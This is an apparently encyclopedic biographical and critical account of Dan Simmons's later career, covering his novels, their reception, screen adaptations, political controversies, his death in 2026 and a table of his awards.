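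The novelist Jo Walton, in *Hugo Nominees* (2011), recalled that she voted for the first time that year and chose *Hyperion*. She called it "the kind of book the Hugos were made for", because the pilgrims' stories gradually reveal a whole universe. Science Fiction Awards Database lists *A Fire in the Sun* first, Anderson's novel second and *Hyperion* third in the magazine *Science Fiction Chronicle*'s poll on the same year's books. Simmons himself described *Hyperion*, the Hugo winner, as half a novel.

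In 1990, readers of *Locus* magazine also gave Simmons two awards, best science fiction novel for *Hyperion* and best horror novel for *Carrion Comfort*. *The Fall of Hyperion* won the Locus Award in 1991 and, as SFWA's *The Fall of Hyperion* records, the British Science Fiction Association's award. It was also nominated for the Nebula, an award given by American science fiction writers. At the 1991 Hugos it lost to Lois McMaster Bujold's *The Vor Game*, according to The Hugo Awards' *1991 Hugo Awards*.

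*Endymion* won none of these prizes, but *The Rise of Endymion* won the 1998 Locus Award, with Joe Haldeman's *Forever Peace* in third place, as the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1998* shows. A month later, at the convention in Baltimore, Hugo voters chose *Forever Peace* over *The Rise of Endymion*, according to The Hugo Awards' *1998 Hugo Awards*.

### Praise, haste and the Church

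Wabash Magazine quotes the *New York Times Book Review*, which compared *Hyperion* to Isaac Asimov's Foundation series and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and the *Washington Post*, which thought it perhaps surpassed Asimov in scope and complexity. Penguin Random House's *Rise of Endymion* also quotes the *New York Times Book Review*, on a novel "distinguished from formulaic space opera by the magnitude of what is at stake", though publishers choose quotations to sell books.

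Clute, who had no commercial interest in the books, rates them just as highly. He treats the four novels as a single 2,000-page narrative, considers them definitive for the reinvention of space opera in the 1990s, and wrote after Simmons's death that the work had not dated. He also found one lasting flaw throughout Simmons's writing, an "almost dizzying hastiness" to finish each project and move on to the next.

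Simmons's working habits fit the complaint. He told Wabash Magazine in 1998 that he had written sixteen books in eleven years and always began a new one three days after finishing the last. He was exhausted by then and, a couple of months earlier, had told his agent he wanted to burn everything he had written. But his speed is weak evidence against the Cantos in particular. He wrote the first two volumes in eighteen months, and critics admire their construction most. He then left the story alone for four years before writing the later two, in which he had to rearrange much of what came before.

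The treatment of the Church drew a different kind of objection. SF Encyclopedia describes Simmons's antipathy to organised Christianity as "as unrelenting and argued as Philip Pullman's" in the *His Dark Materials* trilogy, where a powerful Church is the enemy. When White suggested that he was harshly critical of Catholicism and organised religion in general, Simmons denied it. He said the Church in the Endymion books is a future one that has regained worldly power by controlling immortality, and that he had "no axe to grind". He similarly told BookPage that he was not against the Church, but that control over other people corrupts almost everyone who has it, with especially tragic results in religions.

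The priest's tale supports him. Simmons based Duré partly on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit who imagined humanity joining into a single planetary mind. Duré accepts years of agony to keep the cruciform from bringing his Church a false resurrection. Simmons complained that readers and reviewers overlooked this, and also overlooked that Aenea preaches essentially Teilhard's vision. Her movement also becomes an organised religion by the end. Simmons thought French critics understood this side of the books best because they took theology more seriously.

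Still, the Vatican is the oppressor in both of the long Endymion novels, and no comparable Catholic institution resists it. Simmons's claim to neutrality also fits poorly with what he told Wabash Magazine. He had grown up Catholic and found little comfort in the Church, and he said he had to "speak for the people who don't find solace in religion".

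## Later novels, screen versions and honours, 1991–2026

### The price of changing genre

Simmons once believed that readers would follow him from one genre to another, but by 1998 he had given up the idea. He told *Wabash Magazine* that one of his horror novels could reach 600,000 buyers, of whom just 18 would go on to his science fiction. The 18 was a joke, and the real overlap was probably larger, since *Locus* readers had given him prizes in both genres in 1990, but his point about sales was serious. He told *Locus* in 2002 that even if his first detective novel were his twentieth book, a shop whose computer checked only his crime sales would order one copy.

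Simmons said publishers wanted an author to keep writing the same kind of book. He admitted that this made business sense but refused to do it, so he needed several publishers. Bantam published his science fiction, Putnam his horror, and Avon his mainstream novels. Publishers Weekly counted five publishers in his first twenty years of writing.

He put up with this partly because reading only one genre would have bored him, and he saw no reason to write in only one. He also liked learning each genre's conventions and paying tribute to its best writers. He expected other novelists to make the same effort, and complained that literary authors who tried science fiction often repeated what specialists had done better decades before.

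In a 1991 speech, Simmons urged genre writers to judge their work by the same standards as everyone else. He compared literary fiction to grey, poorly stocked East Berlin and genre fiction to the livelier West, which he said needed to kick down the wall. In Salon's *The outsider*, he admitted that hardly anyone had noticed the speech.

### Elm Haven

*Summer of Night* (1991) is about children in the small town of Elm Haven, Illinois, who fight an ancient evil in the summer of 1960. Simmons based the setting on Brimfield, Illinois, where he had spent the happiest years of his childhood. He named one of the children, Duane McBride, after Duane Hockenberry, a friend and rival writer at Wabash who was murdered in 1971, soon after their graduation. The fictional Duane dies horribly partway through the book. Simmons considered him perhaps the most interesting character he had created, and readers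 wrote to protest against his death.

Simmons's most honoured short story is "This Year's Class Picture" (1992), about a teacher who carries on with her lessons after the dead have risen, with a class of undead children. Its awards include the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, for short science fiction, and a share of the World Fantasy Award for short fiction.

Characters from *Summer of Night* return as adults in three later horror novels. In *Children of the Night* (1992), one of them, now a priest, goes to Romania, where Dracula is still alive and vampirism is a hereditary immune deficiency that drinking blood can correct. Simmons trekked through the Carpathian mountains to research the book. John Clute wrote in SF Encyclopedia that linking vampires to AIDS and to Romania's recent history arguably trivialised both, and that Simmons had already handled the theme more forcefully in *Carrion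 Comfort*. *Fires of Eden* (1994) is set in Hawaii and includes an earlier adventure there involving Mark Twain.

*A Winter Haunting* (2002) began as "Going East", a realistic novel about a divorced couple driving across America. Over a few years it became a ghost story about Dale Stewart, another of the Elm Haven children. Dale has wrecked his marriage with an affair and spends a winter in a haunted house near his old home. Simmons took much of it from Henry James's "The Jolly Corner", in which a man returns to his childhood home and meets the ghost of the person he might have been.

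Dale suffers from depression, as Simmons had. The exhaustion Simmons described in 1998 was the end of a severe illness that began in late 1997 and left him unable to read or write for months. He could write fiction again before he could read it, and began *Darwin's Blade* (2000), a comic thriller about an accident investigator. His brother Wayne, who did that job in California, supplied closed case files, and Simmons usually had to tone the accidents down. In Wabash Magazine's *Keep in Touch*, he credited his recovery to medication rather than writing. He told Salon that he had not tried to portray the illness fully in *A Winter Haunting* because it was almost beyond description. He said Dale's depression was mostly a device to get the character into the house.

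### Joe Kurtz

Simmons was still working on *A Winter Haunting* when Karen's father was dying, and the couple spent much of their time in hospitals and nursing homes. Simmons could do nothing for his father-in-law, and he wanted to write something short and simple. In two months he finished *Hardcase*, the first novel about Joe Kurtz, a private investigator who could always act. His model was the terse crime series Donald Westlake wrote as Richard Stark. Simmons kept the chapters short, used almost no adjectives and made "said" his only verb for speech. He set the book in Buffalo, where Karen grew up.

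HarperCollins had Simmons under contract for four novels but turned down *Hardcase*. He considered publishing it under a pseudonym until St. Martin's persuaded him to use his own name. It came out in 2001, followed by *Hard Freeze* (2002) and *Hard as Nails* (2003). Simmons did not resent the refusal, telling Publishers Weekly that HarperCollins had published his historical fiction, a thriller, horror and science fiction, and "had to draw the line somewhere".

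### *Ilium* and *Olympos*

Simmons also wrote science fiction outside the Endymion books after 1990. *The Hollow Man* (1992), which he expanded from "Eyes I Dare Not Meet in Dreams", follows a grieving telepath on a journey based on Dante's. *Ilium* (2003) and *Olympos* (2005) were on the scale of the Cantos. He decided to write them after reading a 1993 *New Yorker* article by David Denby, who had gone back to university and found the *Iliad* alien to every modern way of thinking. Simmons wanted to spend a few years immersed in that strangeness.

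In *Ilium*, posthumans with immense powers live on Olympus Mons, a volcano on Mars, and play the parts of the Greek gods. They have brought a twentieth-century Homer scholar back to life to observe and report on the Trojan War. The last humans on Earth lead pampered, ignorant lives. Two thinking machines from near Jupiter travel to Mars to find out whether the gods are endangering the solar system. Simmons named the scholar, Thomas Hockenberry, after his murdered friend.

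Simmons told Steven H Silver in a 2003 interview for the website SF Site that his Greeks and Trojans speak mostly in Homer's words. Caliban, the monster from Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, speaks almost entirely in lines from a poem by Robert Browning.

Simmons struggled with the plot of *Ilium*, which he compared to a cage of snakes that he had to tie into a knot. Whenever he had hold of three, he said, the fourth bit him. He gave up email for a month and took only important phone calls. The manuscript ran to 1,053 pages. The novel won the Locus Award and was nominated for a Hugo. Clute found it lighter in touch than the Cantos, but thought its plot might at times be going nowhere, without the seriousness that justified the earlier books' games.

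### Real people in invented plots

*The Crook Factory* (1999) is about the amateur spy ring Ernest Hemingway ran in Cuba in 1942. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Dan Simmons*, Simmons said he had researched Hemingway for seven years. He tried to find out where his historical characters were on almost every day of that spring and summer, and almost everything they say or do in the novel is something they had said or done in similar circumstances. He disliked novels that claimed to know what a real person was thinking. His agent, Richard Curtis, pointed out that no thriller would have the anticlimax near the end, but Simmons kept it, partly because it had happened.

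Simmons allowed himself more freedom in later historical novels. *Drood* (2009) begins with the train crash that Charles Dickens survived in 1865, and is narrated by Dickens's friend and rival Wilkie Collins, a jealous opium addict. Simmons did not admire Dickens's sentimentality, but Dickens's last years interested him. In *Black Hills* (2010), the spirit of the dying General Custer enters a Sioux boy, who grows up to work at Mount Rushmore. *The Abominable* (2013) follows a climbing party on Everest in the 1920s. *The Fifth Heart* (2015) was the last novel he published. In it, Sherlock Holmes, who has begun to suspect that he is fictional, travels to America with Henry James in 1893 to investigate the death of Clover Adams, the wife of the historian Henry Adams.

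Little, Brown published all of these books, as it did every new Simmons novel from 2007 on. After two decades of moving between publishers, he had found one that would take historical fiction, horror and a political thriller.

### *The Terror*

*The Terror* (2007), about Sir John Franklin's lost Arctic expedition, was Simmons's first book with Little, Brown. He had read true stories of polar exploration since childhood and thought nothing in the current space programme compared with the isolation and hardship the explorers had endured.

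Franklin left England in 1845 with two Royal Navy ships, HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror*, to complete the Northwest Passage, a sea route between the Atlantic and the Pacific north of Canada. None of the 129 men who sailed into the Arctic returned. According to a note that searchers found in 1859, ice trapped the ships off King William Island in September 1846, and Franklin died the following June. In April 1848, the 105 survivors abandoned the ships under Francis Crozier, the captain of *Terror*, and set out for the mainland on foot. Inuit testimony and cut marks on bones indicate that some of them turned to cannibalism.

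Simmons gave SFFWorld a figure of 126 men, the number left after three died in the first winter. He also said that the searches were "all to no avail", which is true in the sense that nobody found a survivor, but the searchers did work out roughly what happened.

He kept that outline and filled the gaps. Cold, scurvy and bad tinned food would be enough to kill most of the crew, but he added the Tuunbaq, a huge beast resembling a polar bear that hunts them on the ice. He also invented Lady Silence, a young Inuit woman with no tongue. Cornelius Hickey, the novel's worst human villain, has the name and job of a real caulker's mate on *Terror*, but his crimes are invented. Simmons also invented Crozier's fate, in which Lady Silence rescues him and he gives up his old life to live with her among her people. Near the end, Crozier finds *Terror* and burns it. In 2016, nine years after the novel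 came out, searchers found the real ship on the seabed in excellent condition.

Simmons had nearly finished the book before he found an origin for its monster. Karen decided that he needed a break and booked a cruise in Quebec. On the way, they stopped at a gallery in Quebec City and bought a sculpture of Sedna, a sea goddess in Inuit mythology. Simmons said in Wabash Magazine's *Something Only Your Soul Knew* (2019) that he already knew the myth, but the sculpture showed him how it could explain the creature. In the novel, Sedna makes the Tuunbaq to kill other spirits, and banishes it to the far north when it turns on her. Simmons compared the idea to a jigsaw piece that had rolled under the couch. He celebrated, the only time he had done so before finishing a book.

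The Tuunbaq has no source in Inuit tradition. As in *Song of Kali*, Simmons attached a monster of his own to a real people's religion, but this time he gave the people a better role. The Inuit have learned to live alongside the creature, while the British officers ignore what the Inuit know and lead their men further into danger.

Stephen King called the novel "a brilliant, massive combination of history and supernatural horror". It became a bestseller, won the International Horror Guild Award, and was a finalist for the Bram Stoker Award and the British Fantasy Society's prize.

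The American network AMC made *The Terror* into a ten-part television series in 2018. Jared Harris played Crozier, and Simmons thought him "a damned good actor". The series changed the ending by having the Tuunbaq die, but Simmons did not expect an adaptation to follow a novel closely. He was interested in what a team of perhaps 200 people would do with a story he had written alone. He and Karen watched the series on DVD before the broadcast, and they most often commented that the makers had done something "pretty nicely".

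However, it did not fulfil his old ambition to see one of his books as a film. He still wanted to watch one in a dark cinema among strangers eating popcorn. He had written five drafts of a screenplay for *Children of the Night*, and in 2000 expected filming to begin that autumn, but the film never appeared.

### Filming *Hyperion*

Attempts to film *Hyperion* go back at least to 2003, when Simmons told Silver that a leading studio had optioned the novels and was considering one of the three best directors then working. Simmons was to be a full producer. He hoped the writers would rebuild the story for the screen, keeping only its main characters and themes.

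In 2009 Warner Bros. and the producer Graham King chose Scott Derrickson to direct a film combining *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion*. Trevor Sands's script had to condense two long novels, one of them made up of six tales. That version stalled, and in 2011 the actor Bradley Cooper said he wanted to take over the project. In 2015 the television channel Syfy announced a miniseries with Cooper and King among the producers. A series would have suited the pilgrims' tales better, since each could have had its own episode, but it was still in development two years later.

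Cooper and King took the project back to Warner Bros. as a feature film in November 2021, with Tom Spezialy as writer. It is the latest version announced, and it had not been made when Simmons died.

### The dispute over *Flashback*

*Flashback* (2011) is a detective novel set in a bankrupt, broken-up United States, where much of the population takes a drug that lets them relive their memories. Israel has been destroyed, and an Islamic caliphate rules much of the world. The characters blame the collapse on welfare spending, immigration and weakness abroad, especially under Barack Obama. Many critics took this as Simmons's own political argument and objected to it as a right-wing attack on Obama that was hostile to immigrants and Muslims.

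Simmons replied that he had written the story as early as 1991 and that the president in it "used to be Reagan". He said he would have used whoever was in office if he had waited a few more years. According to Shelf Awareness' *Obituary Note* (2026), he also complained that people who called him a Nazi or a racist knew nothing of his civil rights work or the speeches he had written for Democratic candidates.

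The dates partly support this. A novella called "Flashback", about three generations of a family and the same drug, appeared in his collection *Lovedeath* in 1993, so the premise cannot have begun as an attack on Obama. But a version in which Ronald Reagan ruined the country would have needed a different argument, because Reagan campaigned against welfare spending and could hardly have been blamed for generosity to the poor. The novella is therefore the source of the drug and the national decline, but it does not answer the objection to the later book's politics.

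The caliphate also fits Simmons's later concerns better than those of 1991. In 2006 he posted a piece on his website in which a time traveller warns of a long war with Islam. Some readers accused him of calling for genocide. He told SFFWorld that the piece was a cautionary tale in the tradition of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and that his attackers had misread it by taking it out of context.

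Simmons's account of his own past is believable. As a student he volunteered for Eugene McCarthy's anti-war presidential campaign in 1968, and decades later he still thought Robert Kennedy might have been the country's last, best chance. But he told Wabash Magazine in the early 2000s that he had become much more conservative. A writer's record on civil rights also cannot establish what a particular novel implies about Muslims or immigrants.

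### *Omega Canyon*

Simmons published little after *The Fifth Heart*. He spent part of his last decade on *Omega Canyon*, a thriller set at Los Alamos, where American scientists built the first atomic bomb. According to Risingshadow, the hero, Paul, is a refugee academic from Germany who believes that his wife and child have died in a concentration camp. A German spy proves to him that they are alive, and he must betray the project to keep them alive.

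Little, Brown postponed *Omega Canyon* more than once. In March 2026, the website of its parent company, Hachette Book Group, still listed the novel for preorder with a release date of 2 September 2025. Risingshadow listed a later date, 6 May 2026, but there is no sign that the novel came out then either. Shelf Awareness reported that Simmons was still completing it when he died, so it is unclear how much he had finished and whether another writer or an editor would have to complete it.

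Simmons died in Longmont on 21 February 2026, after a stroke. He was 77.

### Counting the books and the prizes

Penguin Random House credits Simmons with 32 novels, but the correct figure is 25, as listed in SF Encyclopedia. His family, on Dignity Memorial, counted 31 "novels and short story collections", and a total in the thirties is possible only if it includes collections and stories published as separate small books. Simmons also counted loosely, claiming 24 novels when *The Terror* came out, although the encyclopedia lists 20 up to that point.

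The Science Fiction Awards Database lists twelve Locus Awards for Simmons. Older blurbs that mention nine are out of date, since he had won nine by 1995 and won his tenth in 1998. The database also lists four Bram Stoker Awards, one more than Shelf Awareness reports. Shelf Awareness and his family credit him with a Shirley Jackson Award, a prize for psychological horror and dark fantasy, but *The Terror* was only a nominee.

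The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Dan Simmons Chronology* dates his World Horror Convention Grand Master award, given for his whole career in the genre, to 2013. According to his family, the honour that meant most to him was his honorary doctorate from Wabash, the college he had once tried to leave for lack of money.

| Honour | Number | Work and year presented |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo Award | 1 | *Hyperion* (1990) |
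| World Fantasy Award | 2 | *Song of Kali* (1986); "This Year's Class Picture" (1993, tied) |
| Bram Stoker Award | 4 | *Carrion Comfort* (1990); *Prayers to Broken Stones* (1992); "This Year's Class Picture" (1993); "Dying in Bangkok" (1994) |
| Locus Award | 12 | *Carrion Comfort*, *Hyperion* (1990); *The Fall of Hyperion*, "Entropy's Bed at Midnight" (1991); *Summer of Night*, "All Dracula's Children" (1992); *Children of the Night* (1993); "Dying in Bangkok" (1994); *Fires of Eden* (1995); *The Rise of Endymion* (1998); "Orphans of the Helix" (2000); *Ilium* (2004) |
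| International Horror Guild Award | 2 | *A Winter Haunting* (2003); *The Terror* (2008) |
| Honorary doctorate, Wabash College | 1 | Career (1995) |
| World Horror Convention Grand Master | 1 | Career (2013) |
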